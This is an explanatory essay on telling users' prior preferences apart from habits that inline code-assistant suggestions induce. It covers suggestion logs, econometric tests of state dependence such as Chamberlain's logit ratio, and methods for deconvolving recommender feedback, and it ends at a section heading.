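# Telling users' own preferences apart from habits taught by an assistant's suggestions

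## What an accepted suggestion records

Coding and writing assistants suggest text as a person types, and the person can accept a suggestion with one key press or keep typing. The companies that make these assistants store which suggestions each user accepted and which they passed over, and several use those records to build the next version. Using them this way treats an acceptance as evidence of what the user wanted.

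After half a year with an assistant, a user has seen thousands of its suggestions. They may accept the next one because they wanted exactly that all along, because they have come to trust the tool, or because pressing the key has become automatic. Earlier suggestions may also have changed their taste. The stored records are the easiest place to look for differences between these cases, so their contents matter.

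### How inline suggestions work

The most familiar kind of suggestion in a code editor is ghost text, dimmed characters at the cursor that show how the current line or a whole block might continue. According to *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Visual Studio Code's guide to GitHub's coding assistant, Tab accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line. The user can also ignore the suggestion and keep typing. Copilot also offers "next edit" suggestions, which change existing code, sometimes far from the cursor. Writing assistants that finish sentences in emails work on the same principle.

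Some of the newest systems plan several edits at once. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes a model that can return a series of edits in one response. The editor holds the later edits and shows the next one as soon as the developer accepts the first, so the developer can accept several changes in a row by pressing Tab repeatedly.

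Many suggestions never reach the screen. The software decides when to call the model, and it may discard the result if the user has kept typing or if a filter predicts that the user will reject it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of model calls at JetBrains, which makes code editors, led to a visible suggestion.

### One row of the log

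Take a Python developer, Ruth, who builds lists with explicit loops:

```python
names = []
for u in users:
    if u.active:
        names.append(u.name)
```

Her new assistant keeps offering the same thing as a list comprehension, Python's one-line form for building a list:

```python
names = [u.name for u in users if u.active]
```

In her first weeks she types past these suggestions. Six months later she accepts most of them. Here are two rows from her interaction log, with invented values:

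| Field | Week 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | code around the cursor, ending in `names =` | code around the cursor, ending in `names =` |
| Suggestion | the comprehension | the comprehension |
| Time shown | 10:42:07 | 15:20:31 |
| Outcome | ignored; she typed something else | accepted |
| Time to outcome | 1.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Later edits | none, as she took nothing | unchanged after 5 minutes |

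Real logs look much like this. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used records from Copilot users at Microsoft and reduced each event to a time, an action, a prompt (the portion of code sent to the model) and a suggestion. Amazon lists the fields logged for its assistant, Q Developer, in *Identificazione delle azioni di utenti specifici con Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, an Italian edition of its AWS documentation. They include the programming language, whether the suggestion was a line or a block, the delay before it appeared, and the outcome. A separate event records the percentage of the suggested code that the user has since modified.

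An acceptance is fairly unambiguous, since the user has to do something. What counts as a rejection is mostly a convention. Microsoft's interface for VS Code extensions separates suggestions the user explicitly rejected from those they ignored, and flags whether what the user typed differed from an ignored suggestion. De Moor and colleagues counted both kinds as negative when they trained their models. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) assumed a rejection after 30 seconds of inactivity. A plugin in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* reports a refusal if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Another of Amazon's logs, according to AWS's *Logging users' prompts in Amazon Q Developer*, keeps the suggestions that users accepted or "actively rejected", so a suggestion that Ruth typed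 past would presumably not appear there.

The counts also change for reasons unrelated to users' preferences. In one Copilot experiment, the Microsoft teams stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, without changing the model, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%.

Later edits reveal a little more about what users prefer. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, checked whether accepted code remained, unchanged or mostly unchanged, at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes after acceptance. This check excludes suggestions that a user accepted and promptly deleted, but it can't separate code that the user examined and approved from code that the user never looked at again.

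### What the row leaves out

The largest gap in the file is what the user would have written unaided. When Ruth ignores a suggestion, she types her own version and the file preserves it, though she has already seen the suggestion, so her version isn't quite unaided. When she presses Tab, she never writes her own version, so it is missing from exactly the rows that a developer would treat as successes.

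Mozannar and colleagues gave this missing quantity a place in a formula. They measured the value of a suggestion in time. If the assistant shows one, the expected time to finish the piece of code is

E[verifying] + P(accept) × E[editing, if accepted] + P(reject) × E[writing, if rejected]

where E means the expected time for an activity and P a probability. The value of the suggestion is the expected time to write the code with no suggestion, minus this sum, minus any time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear. The unaided writing time is the counterfactual part, and it proved out of reach. So did the easier parts. Even for verifying time, where the log has timestamps at both ends, their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They fell back on the probability of acceptance, which they could estimate. And their counterfactual concerns only how long Ruth would have taken. Whether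 she would have written a loop or a comprehension is a further unknown.

The log also doesn't record what the user was doing when the suggestion appeared, such as reading it, thinking about something else, or looking up documentation. In earlier work, the same group had 21 programmers review their sessions and label 1,096 suggestions with their state of mind at the time. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without those labels and 83.6% with them. The true gain could be smaller, because knowing whether they had accepted a suggestion may have influenced how the programmers labeled it. Still, acceptance seems to depend a good deal on factors other than the suggestion and the code around it.

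Mozannar and colleagues note that an acceptance can be read as preferring the suggestion to no suggestion. This is weaker evidence than a preference for the suggestion over other finished code. Ruth was choosing between a finished comprehension and typing code herself, with no finished loop to compare it to.

Developers still use these records to train models and to decide which suggestions to show. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data that includes the outputs users accept or modify, unless individual subscribers opt out. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the Cursor editor's model is rewarded directly when users accept its suggestions. JetBrains uses accepted and refused suggestions to train the filters that hide unpromising ones. Users can't accept or refuse a hidden suggestion, so each filter affects the records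 used to train the next one. De Moor and colleagues had to turn off their existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones.

### Five routes to the same key press

The assistant probably keeps offering comprehensions to someone who writes loops partly because of its training. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a Copilot model built on "modern, idiomatic" code, which in Python includes plenty of comprehensions. It is harder to say why Ruth adopted them, since at least five explanations fit.

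She may have formed a *learned expectation* about the suggestions. She still prefers loops, but she has learned over months of use that the comprehensions are nearly always correct, so she now glances at them instead of tracing them through. This reduces her verifying time in the formula above, so that accepting the suggestion now takes less effort than typing the loop, when it used to take more. If the assistant got worse and she noticed, she would go back to checking and accept fewer suggestions, even though her taste had not changed.

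A user may also accept a suggestion out of habit, pressing Tab with little evaluation. One way to look for this is to plant errors. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, mixed deliberately wrong lines in with the ordinary suggestions, counted each acceptance of one as a failed attention check, and timed how long students waited before acting. Rejections can be automatic too, and *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) classed any made within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. A failed attention check doesn't prove habit, however, because a user who has good reason to trust the assistant will also miss a planted error now and then. If trust was the reason, it should fall once the user learns of the errors, whereas a habit may persist.

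A third explanation is *changed taste*. The comprehension now looks right to Ruth and the loop looks clumsy. She would write comprehensions even on a machine with no assistant installed. If the suggestions caused this, it is an induced preference in the full sense, because they changed what she wants as well as what she does.

With *adapted input*, Ruth changes what she types before the suggestion appears, because she has learned how to get suggestions she will accept. She writes a short comment, "names of active users", types an opening bracket and waits. Visual Studio Code's guide recommends similar techniques, including descriptive names, focused comments and an example of the desired pattern in an open file. It also warns that suggestions can repeat patterns in the surrounding code, so each comprehension she accepts may make the next one more likely. Her acceptance rate can therefore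 rise without any change in her standards.

There is some evidence that users adjust to how an assistant behaves. JetBrains tested a filter set to block about 20% of requests for suggestions, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users changing how they interacted with the tool, which created more occasions for suggestions. This doesn't show that people learn to write for the assistant, but it does make it risky to treat the "context" field as the user's independent input. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the same point about chatbots, where a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

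Finally, Ruth may have *learned that the comprehension is better*. It is shorter, it usually runs somewhat faster than a loop that appends, and many Python reviewers expect it. The suggestions introduced her to the form, as a colleague's code review could have, but her reasons for using it now don't depend on the assistant. If she found that the speed gain is negligible on her data and that her reviewers don't care, she might return to loops, whereas those facts wouldn't change her mind if her taste had changed.

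Several of these could be true of her at once, or she might accept comprehensions first on trust, then out of habit, and later because she likes them. All of them can produce the month-six row in the table. Her quick decision doesn't show which of them apply, since trust, habit and a settled liking for comprehensions would each make her fast.

### Three senses of "her own preference"

Asking whether an acceptance reflects Ruth's own preference sounds like one question, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

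Her *prior preference* is what she would have chosen before using the assistant. She would have chosen the loop, and her old code is good evidence of that.

Ruth's *counterfactual preference* is what she would choose today had she never used the assistant. It is easily confused with her prior preference, but her preferences could have changed over those six months for other reasons. Suppose that in the third month she joined a team whose style guide asks for comprehensions, and that this alone would have persuaded her to use them. Her acceptances then differ from her prior preference but match her counterfactual one, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the change to the assistant. If she hadn't joined the team, she might still be writing loops without the assistant, and the comparison would be roughly right.

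Her *endorsed preference* is what she still wants after learning how the preference arose and considering the alternatives. Someone could show Ruth from her own log that she hardly wrote a comprehension before the suggestions began, then give her both versions of twenty functions to compare. She might keep the comprehension for simple filters and go back to loops for nested conditions, because a loop is easier to step through when something breaks. Then, for nested conditions in the new-team story, her prior preference is the loop, her counterfactual preference is the comprehension, and her endorsed preference is the loop again, for a reason she didn't have before.

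The earliest rows of Ruth's log come close to showing her prior preference, although she was already responding to suggestions. No row can show her counterfactual preference, because she was using the assistant when every row was recorded. Somebody would have to ask her to learn her endorsed preference. GitHub's list of training data includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a user gives those without any account of where her taste came from.

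### Cause and standing

An accepted suggestion raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is factual and concerns what caused the acceptance, including whether Ruth would have pressed Tab without the earlier suggestions and how they influenced her. The second is whether the acceptance should count as a reason to give her more comprehensions or to train a model on her choice, which depends on a standard for judging preferences.

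The answers can fall in any combination. A developer who has always built database queries by pasting users' input straight into the command has a preference that no assistant induced, but it leaves the database open to attack, so a company would have good reason not to train on it. If the suggestions led Ruth to accept the comprehension by teaching her its real advantages, it seems perverse to discard her acceptance because they caused it. Li and colleagues observe that advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, and that an assessment has to specify the adverse outcome to call a change harmful. Habit is less clear-cut, because Ruth may accept a comprehension without looking at it, be glad of it afterwards, and not want to spend more attention on such things.

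## Separating stable taste from habit in a sequence of choices

The month-six row in Ruth's log fits at least five explanations, but the log has thousands of rows in chronological order. If she accepts comprehensions out of a settled taste, having accepted one before should not affect whether she accepts the next. Her acceptances should cluster if each one makes the next more likely. But acceptances also look clustered when a log mixes people who nearly always accept with people who hardly ever do.

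Economists met this problem in people's work histories. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, began with accidents, labor force participation and unemployment, where people who have experienced an event once are more likely to experience it again. One spell of unemployment may cause the next by damaging someone's prospects, which economists call state dependence. Or the person may have had poor prospects all along, which led to both spells. Economists call such lasting differences between people heterogeneity.

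Whether a temporary push has lasting effects depends on this distinction, as *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Dynamic Panel Data Models with a Fixed T* (2026) points out for economic policies. Suppose a company promotes comprehensions heavily to new users for a month and then stops. If users differ only in their lasting tastes, they will then accept comprehensions as often as they would have without the promotion. Under state dependence, the extra acceptances that month lead to more later, and a model trained on those later acceptances learns partly from the promotion.

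Economists often use "habit" to mean any kind of state dependence. That includes pressing Tab with little evaluation, but also cases where earlier acceptances built the user's trust or changed their tastes.

### Two suggestions are too few

Suppose there are two populations of users, and we record 1 when a user accepts a suggestion and 0 when they don't. In population A, half the users accept each suggestion with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, regardless of their earlier choices. In population B, every user accepts the first suggestion with probability 0.5, and each later one with probability 0.82 after an acceptance and 0.18 after a rejection.

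With two suggestions per user, each sequence of choices is equally likely in both populations. The sequence 11 has probability ½(0.9 × 0.9) + ½(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41 in population A and 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 in population B. In both populations, 10 and 01 each have probability 0.09, and 00 has probability 0.41. Even with data from a million users, an analyst could not tell the populations apart, although promoting comprehensions would have no effect on later choices in A and a large effect in B.

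A third suggestion separates them:

| Sequence | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 111 and 000 | 0.365 each | 0.3362 each |
| 110, 011, 100 and 001 | 0.045 each | 0.0738 each |
| 101 and 010 | 0.045 each | 0.0162 each |

In population A, a user's probability never changes, so the order of the choices doesn't matter and 110 is as likely as 101. In population B, 101 is much rarer than 110 because it requires two switches instead of one. Among 10,000 users from each population, an analyst should find about 450 with each sequence in A, but about 738 with 110 and 162 with 101 in B.

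A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. The model in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) gives each person a fixed probability of making a choice in given circumstances, so choices made in the same circumstances must be exchangeable. Under this model, two choices per person are enough to calculate how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. The calculation gives 64% for population A, but it also gives 64% for population B, which has no lasting differences. With three suggestions, the analyst could have tested exchangeability first and rejected the model. But de Paula and Tamer warn that a failed test doesn't show whether past choices mattered, people's types changed, or the chance influences on their choices carried over from one occasion to the next.

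### When both are at work

Real users probably differ in their tastes and also respond to their own past choices. The usual model for this is a logit, which works with the log-odds of accepting: the logarithm of the probability of accepting divided by the probability of not accepting. For each user the log-odds are

a + g × (1 if the user accepted the previous suggestion, 0 if not)

Here *a* is a personal constant, high for people who like the suggestions and low for people who don't, and *g* is the strength of state dependence.

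If each user has made only a few choices, estimating an *a* for every user along with *g* produces large errors in each *a*, and those errors distort *g* no matter how many users there are. A longer stretch of each user's log would shrink the errors. Assistants have long logs, but treating *a* as constant over thousands of suggestions assumes that taste did not change for months, which is the point in question.

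The econometrician Gary Chamberlain (1985) found a way to get *g* from short sequences without estimating any of the personal constants. Compare users whose first four outcomes were 0011 with users whose outcomes were 0101. Both groups started with a rejection and accepted twice. For a user with constant *a*, the probabilities of the three later choices are:

| Suggestion | Sequence 0011 | Sequence 0101 |
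|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 / (1 + e^a) | e^a / (1 + e^a) |
| Third | e^a / (1 + e^a) | 1 / (1 + e^(a+g)) |
| Fourth | e^(a+g) / (1 + e^(a+g)) | e^a / (1 + e^a) |

Multiplying down the columns gives the same denominator on both sides, (1 + e^a)² × (1 + e^(a+g)). The numerators are e^(2a+g) for 0011 and e^(2a) for 0101. The probability of the initial rejection is also the same on both sides, so

P(0011) / P(0101) = e^g

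The personal constant cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio is e^g for every user and therefore for any mixture of users. If 300 users produced 0011 and 150 produced 0101, then e^g = 2 and g = 0.69, so accepting one suggestion doubles the odds of accepting the next. With these counts, the standard error is 0.1, and g plausibly lies between about 0.5 and 0.9.

The comparison works whatever led to the first choice. This helps with real logs, which may begin after a user has already used another assistant for years. Methods that assume how the first recorded choice relates to a person's taste can produce large errors if the assumption is wrong. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria, 2022) cites work by Simonov and colleagues in which the wrong assumption produced errors more than twice the size of the true effect, even with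 over three years of shopping history.

However, the cancellation depends on the shape of the logit curve. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, describe Chamberlain's later result that, for yes-or-no choices, removing the constants this way pins down *g* only if the chance element in each choice follows a logistic distribution. There is no particular reason to expect this of users' momentary whims. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2022), whose work Aguirregabiria also describes, used a much more flexible model of shoppers, but without a randomised experiment they could only put bounds on the effect of past purchases.

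### From g to a change in acceptances

Doubling the odds can change behaviour a lot or very little. A user who accepts half of all suggestions after a rejection would accept two-thirds after an acceptance, while a user who accepts 1.8% after a rejection would accept 3.5%. In *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021) stress that almost nothing can be learned from the size of *g* alone about the average effect on behaviour, which depends on how the personal constants are spread. They also proved that four choices per person are enough to identify this average, which many researchers had believed was impossible with short records.

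For the simple model here, the algebra is short. Let *p* be a user's probability of accepting after a rejection, and *q* the probability of rejecting after an acceptance. An earlier acceptance raises the chance of accepting by (1 − q) − p, which equals (1 − q)(1 − p) − qp. In the logit model (1 − q)(1 − p) is e^g times qp, so the effect is (e^g − 1) × qp. And qp is the probability that a user who starts with a rejection goes on to produce 010, or that one who starts with an acceptance produces 101. Averaging over all users gives

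average effect = (e^g − 1) × [P(010) + P(101)]

In population B, e^g is (0.82/0.18)², or about 20.75, and the two alternating sequences have a combined probability of 0.0324. The formula gives 19.75 × 0.0324 = 0.64, which matches the gap between 0.82 and 0.18. In population A, *g* is zero, so the effect is also zero. With the 300 and 150 users above, e^g − 1 is 1. If 8% of all users alternated over three suggestions, an acceptance would then raise the chance of the next one by 8 percentage points on average.

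### A model update partway through

Assistants change while people use them. Suppose the company installs a better model between the second and third suggestions, which raises everyone's log-odds of accepting by *d*. Users who rejected early and accepted late may then just be responding to better suggestions. Working through the table again with *d* added to the third and fourth rows gives

P(0011) / P(0101) = e^(g+d)

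so an analyst who didn't know about the update would mistake it for state dependence. Users who began with an acceptance provide the correction. For them

P(1010) / P(1100) = e^(d−g)

because state dependence makes 1100 more common relative to 1010, whereas the update makes it less common. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first leaves 2g. Say the log has 300 users with 0011, 150 with 0101, and 180 each with 1010 and 1100. Then g + d = 0.69 and d − g = 0, so *g* and *d* are both about 0.35. Half of what looked like state dependence was the update.

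This works because the third and fourth suggestions both came after the update. If the update had come between them, the denominators would no longer match and the personal constants would stay in the ratio. Honoré and Kyriazidou showed in 2000 that, in general, circumstances must be the same for the last two choices. This condition is hard to meet when something changes with every suggestion, such as its length or the delay before it appears.

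Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, give a method for separating stable taste from habit that works even if circumstances differ on every occasion. They reassign a person's choices to different occasions and compare the probability of the reshuffled sequence with that of the original. Reshuffling changes when the person chose each option but not how often, so the constants representing their stable tastes cancel. The method needs at least three choices after the first. It also handles more than two options, so an analyst could treat accepting a whole suggestion, accepting one word of it and ignoring it as separate outcomes.

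They tested it on 47,933 soft drink purchases that 8,100 American households made in 2019. In 59% of cases, a household bought the same category of drink as the time before. In a model without household-specific constants, the previous purchase raised the estimated log-odds of buying the same category again by 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the drink. With a separate constant for each household and drink, the estimates fell to between 0.02 and 0.29, and two of the five were within sampling error of zero. For cola, the estimated effect on the odds fell from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 1.15.

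The model with the inflated estimates adjusted for income, household size and race, which were evidently poor proxies for taste. A developer who adjusted acceptances for programming language and years of experience could make the same mistake. The small estimates don't carry over to assistants, because people buy drinks days or weeks apart but receive suggestions seconds apart. In usage logs from coding assistants, whether a user accepts a suggestion does depend on whether they accepted recent ones.

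### What can imitate state dependence

All of these calculations assume that each user's constant does not change. A change that everyone shares is harmless, because *d* absorbs it, but a change that differs between people can produce a false *g*. Suppose that there was no update and that nobody's last choice affects their next. The users who began with a rejection are newcomers whose log-odds rose by 0.69 between the second and third suggestions as they learned to read comprehensions, while those who began with an acceptance are experienced users whose log-odds stayed the same. These users would produce the same four counts of 300, 150, 180 and 180, and the formula would still give g = 0.35. Using suggestions only minutes apart leaves little time for skill to grow, but it makes another problem worse.

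Consecutive suggestions tend to belong to the same task. Suppose identical users with no state dependence see two suggestions in one file and then two in another. They accept with probability 0.9 in the half of files where a comprehension suits the code, and with probability 0.1 in the other half. Then 0011 has probability 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.1681, and 0101 has probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. The ratio is about 21, so *g* comes out at 3.03, the same as in population B. The counts for users who began with an acceptance also give 3.03, so checking them doesn't reveal the error. An analyst could compare only suggestions made in similar code, but this works only to the extent that the logged context captures what the user was doing.

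If state dependence also differs from person to person, the ratio of 0011 to 0101 gives a weighted average of e^g, with each person weighted by how often they produce 0101. Users with the strongest state dependence rarely alternate, so they count the least. *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Dynamic Panel Data Models with a Fixed T* shows how to recover the full distribution of individual strengths, but only for continuous outcomes such as earnings, and only if outside circumstances are unrelated to strengths and shocks among people with the same starting point.

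### Influence that builds up slowly

In the logit model only the last choice matters, but six months of suggestions may have a cumulative effect on Ruth. Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows that the test can miss such an effect completely. Give every user an urn with one ball marked "accept" and one marked "ignore". At each suggestion the user draws a ball, accepts or ignores the suggestion accordingly, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. Every acceptance makes all later acceptances more likely, and after a hundred suggestions some users accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. The users all started out the same, and the differences between them are due entirely to chance in their early draws.

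Yet 110 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and 101 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. In this urn, the order of choices never affects a sequence's probability, whatever its length. The log therefore has the same distribution as one from users with fixed acceptance probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ratio of 0011 to 0101 gives g = 0. An analyst would conclude that past acceptances had no effect, even though they created these users' tastes.

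Ruth's log has the same weakness in a milder form. If an analyst studies a few hundred suggestions from month six, her constant *a* already includes any effect the assistant had on her taste in the first five months, and the method is designed to remove *a*. It would therefore classify both her prior preference and a fully induced one as stable taste. The soft drink estimates have this limit too, since a household's fixed taste for cola may come from what it drank twenty years ago. Researchers who model recommender systems instead try to reconstruct what people's tastes were before the recommendations began.

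### Suggestions that respond to the user

Many assistants adapt to the person using them, if only because the model's input includes code the user recently accepted. Suppose Ruth has a fixed taste and no state dependence, but after each acceptance the assistant offers something closer to her style, which raises her log-odds of accepting by *h*, and after each rejection it reverts. Her log-odds are then *a* after a rejection and *a* + *h* after an acceptance. This is the same logit model with *h* in place of *g*, so the ratio of 0011 to 0101 recovers *h*. Past acceptances do cause later ones here, but by changing the software rather than Ruth's taste.

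Adding the type of suggestion to the model violates strict exogeneity, the assumption that nothing a person does affects the circumstances they face later. Most of these methods, including the one Dano and colleagues use, rely on this assumption. In *Back to Feedback*, Bonhomme (2025) argues that researchers assume strict exogeneity far too readily. He recommends a weaker assumption, sequential exogeneity, under which current circumstances may depend on past choices but not on future chance influences.

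The weaker assumption limits what can be learned from people's choices. Bonhomme, Kevin Dano and Bryan Graham studied a logit model in which each person has a constant and faces one yes-or-no circumstance that may respond to their past choices in any way. This could be whether the assistant offers a personalized suggestion. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (2023) reports that the effect of that circumstance can never be narrowed to one value, however many choices each person makes. If the circumstance didn't respond to past choices, two choices per person would be enough.

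The data still confine the effect to a range, and in a numerical example that Bonhomme reproduces, going from two periods to four shrank that range almost to a point. The company that runs an assistant can learn more, because it knows how its software picks suggestions. Bonhomme shows that if the software's picks depend only on what the log records, weighting each sequence by the known probabilities of its suggestions makes the ordinary methods valid again. This requires the company to log those probabilities and the software to sometimes pick at random. If the software always shows the personalized suggestion after an acceptance, the company cannot use reweighting to learn what Ruth would have done with a different one.

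### Testing for habit without a formula

Some economists avoid assuming a curve like the logit. They use a revealed-preference test to check whether any utility function could have led to a person's purchases, given the prices they faced. Suppose a shopper who knows future prices buys more coffee in an expensive month than in a cheap one. Leaving impatience aside, no fixed month-by-month taste for coffee can explain this. A taste that grows with the previous month's coffee might explain it, if the shopper drank a lot of coffee just before the expensive month. The researcher writes the requirements as inequalities, and a computer checks whether they can all hold at once.

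Crawford (2010), in *Habits Revealed*, worked out the full set of conditions that choices must meet to fit a model in which shoppers' satisfaction depends on past as well as present consumption and they plan with this in mind. In data that followed individual households, allowing for habits let the model explain considerably more of their behaviour. Some increase was inevitable, because a model with habits rules out less. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) uses a fairer score, predictive success, which penalises models that could fit almost anything. On Spanish households' cigarette purchases, a model in which all past smoking builds up into a lasting stock scored better than one in which only recent smoking matters and one with no habits. For cigarettes at least, the slow influence that a last-choice model misses seems to be the important kind.

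Dropping the formula also makes it harder to tell habit from anticipation, where people's satisfaction today depends on what they will consume later. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) proves that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can tell the two apart unless the researcher assumes something about the shape of people's preferences. Ruth might accept comprehensions because she accepted them last month, or because she is about to join a team that uses them and wants to get used to them.

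It is hard to see how to run such a test on an interaction log, because the tests get their power from changes in price, and pressing Tab takes the same effort every time. The closest equivalent to a price is the time it takes to check a suggestion, which Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict.

### Wants and mistakes

Even an analyst who knew exactly how Ruth would respond to any suggestion after any history could not tell from that alone whether her state dependence is part of what she wants or a lapse from it. The economists settle this by definition in their models. Dano and colleagues assume that the last purchase raises the utility of buying the same thing again, so in their model a shopper who reaches for cola without thinking gets more satisfaction from it. Another modeller could fit the same data by leaving utility unchanged and treating the repetition as an error.

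Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle such disputes. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which says how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Many such pairs fit any given behaviour perfectly. Ruth may be fully rational and want to press Tab exactly when she does. She may want nothing and act on reflex. Or she may want the opposite of what she does and always choose the action that serves her wants least.

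Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly ones, because the silly pairs are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account of Ruth, with sensible aims and particular human weaknesses, is probably more complicated. To reach it, an analyst has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Some of those assumptions are easy to accept, which makes this less of a problem. Few people would dispute that Ruth doesn't want code that fails her own tests, and this rules out the idea that she wants every suggestion she accepts. But it doesn't help with comprehensions, because both versions of her code work. Deciding whether her repeated acceptances reflect a taste or a lapse then requires an assumption that no amount of log data can check.

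Knowing *g* doesn't settle even the factual question of how one acceptance leads to the next. Trust, automatic key presses and a better understanding of comprehensions could each produce g = 0.69. Aguirregabiria lists habits, switching costs and learning as possible sources of dependence on the last choice, and the model combines them all in a single *g*.

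## Reconstructing tastes from before the recommendations

Panel-data tests take a person's existing taste as given. To find what Ruth preferred before the suggestions, an analyst has to work backwards from her later choices, which requires a model of how the suggestions changed her. Researchers have tried this mostly with recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products to show each user. These systems raise the same problem because they learn from choices that their own earlier recommendations influenced.

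### Subtracting the recommender from a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked with very little data: a single table of users' ratings of items, with no dates. They treat the table as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender

Their "true" ratings include the influence of friends and advertisements, so they are closer to a counterfactual preference than to a prior one. Nothing in the table marks where a rating came from, and the paper concedes that separating the two parts is "impossible without strong modeling assumptions". It makes five:

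1. The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from the same user's ratings of similar items. Two items are similar if the same people tend to like both.
2. Users follow recommendations at random, with the same probability for every user and item. This replaces a record of who followed what, which nobody has.
3. Each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings are about the same in the true table as in the observed one.
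4. A single number α, between 0 and 1, describes the strength of the feedback in every round of recommendations.
5. Each round adds less than the one before, so the total stays finite.

If S is the table of similarities between items, repeated rounds of recommendation give

observed = true × (1 + αS + α²S² + α³S³ + …)

The 1 stands for the original ratings, and αS stands for what users added by following recommendations based on those ratings. Each later term covers recommendations based on the previous term's additions.

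To run this backwards, Sinha and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one war film to like others. Each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. In this model the recommender never creates a pattern. It only strengthens existing ones, and it strengthens the strongest most. A pattern with true strength *s* ends up with strength

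s + αs³ + α²s⁵ + … = s / (1 − αs²)

Solving for *s* gives the true strength in terms of the observed strength *o*:

s = −1/(2αo) + √(1/(4α²o²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 becomes 0.78, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.41. The first pattern looked four times as strong as the second, but by this calculation it was originally less than twice as strong.

The calculation needs α, which the table doesn't provide. With α = 0.1, the same two observed strengths become 1.53 and 0.49, so most of the gap would have been there from the start. Both answers fit the observed strengths perfectly. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real data because assuming strong feedback makes influenced ratings easiest to spot. That is a sensible way to find suspicious ratings, but setting α in advance also fixes how much of people's taste is treated as original.

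### What the scores test

Without feedback, each item's corrected ratings should lie on a straight line when plotted against its observed ratings. Sinha and colleagues counted ratings far enough from the line as influenced, and scored each dataset by the share of such ratings.

| Dataset | Source of feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two versions | no recommender | 0.049 and 0.039 |
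| MusicLab songs, weaker influence | other people's downloads | 0.107 |
| MusicLab songs, stronger influence | other people's downloads | 0.151 |
| Beer, wine and food reviews, four datasets | no explicit recommender | 0.121 to 0.222 |
| Netflix films | recommender | 0.266 |
| MovieLens films, three versions of increasing size | recommender | 0.283, 0.303 and 0.382 |

The order of the datasets is encouraging, with Jester at the bottom and the film services at the top. But some review sites without an explicit recommender scored higher than either MusicLab dataset. Gleich, Sinha and Ramani (2017), in slides also called *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, explain that the model attributes any kind of feedback to a recommender.

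The MusicLab comparison is also weaker than it looks. The paper describes the lower-scoring data as coming from people who saw no download counts, but its user numbers, 7,149 and 7,192, match two whole experiments described in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008). In both, about 80% of participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The second experiment strengthened this influence by also sorting the songs by popularity. The participants differed too. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports that 36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Each experiment had a randomly chosen group that saw no counts, and scoring it separately would have been a cleaner test.

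Sinha and colleagues attribute the rise across the MovieLens versions to recommender effects building up over time. That may be right, but they also changed the calculation, using every pattern in the two smaller versions and only the 1,500 strongest in the largest.

None of the real datasets included people's known original tastes, so the scores test whether the method detects feedback, which is easier than recovering what someone liked before it. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2016) itself calls the true ratings "a convenient fiction". In a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 items, where the researchers knew which ratings came from recommendations, the method identified those ratings well. But the simulated recommender worked by item similarity, as the method assumes. The paper's NIPS reviews include the objection that popular recommendation algorithms don't fit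 that assumption, and that real users don't all follow recommendations in the same way. Gleich and colleagues leave a comparison with logs of actual recommendations for future work.

### Measuring a taste that moves

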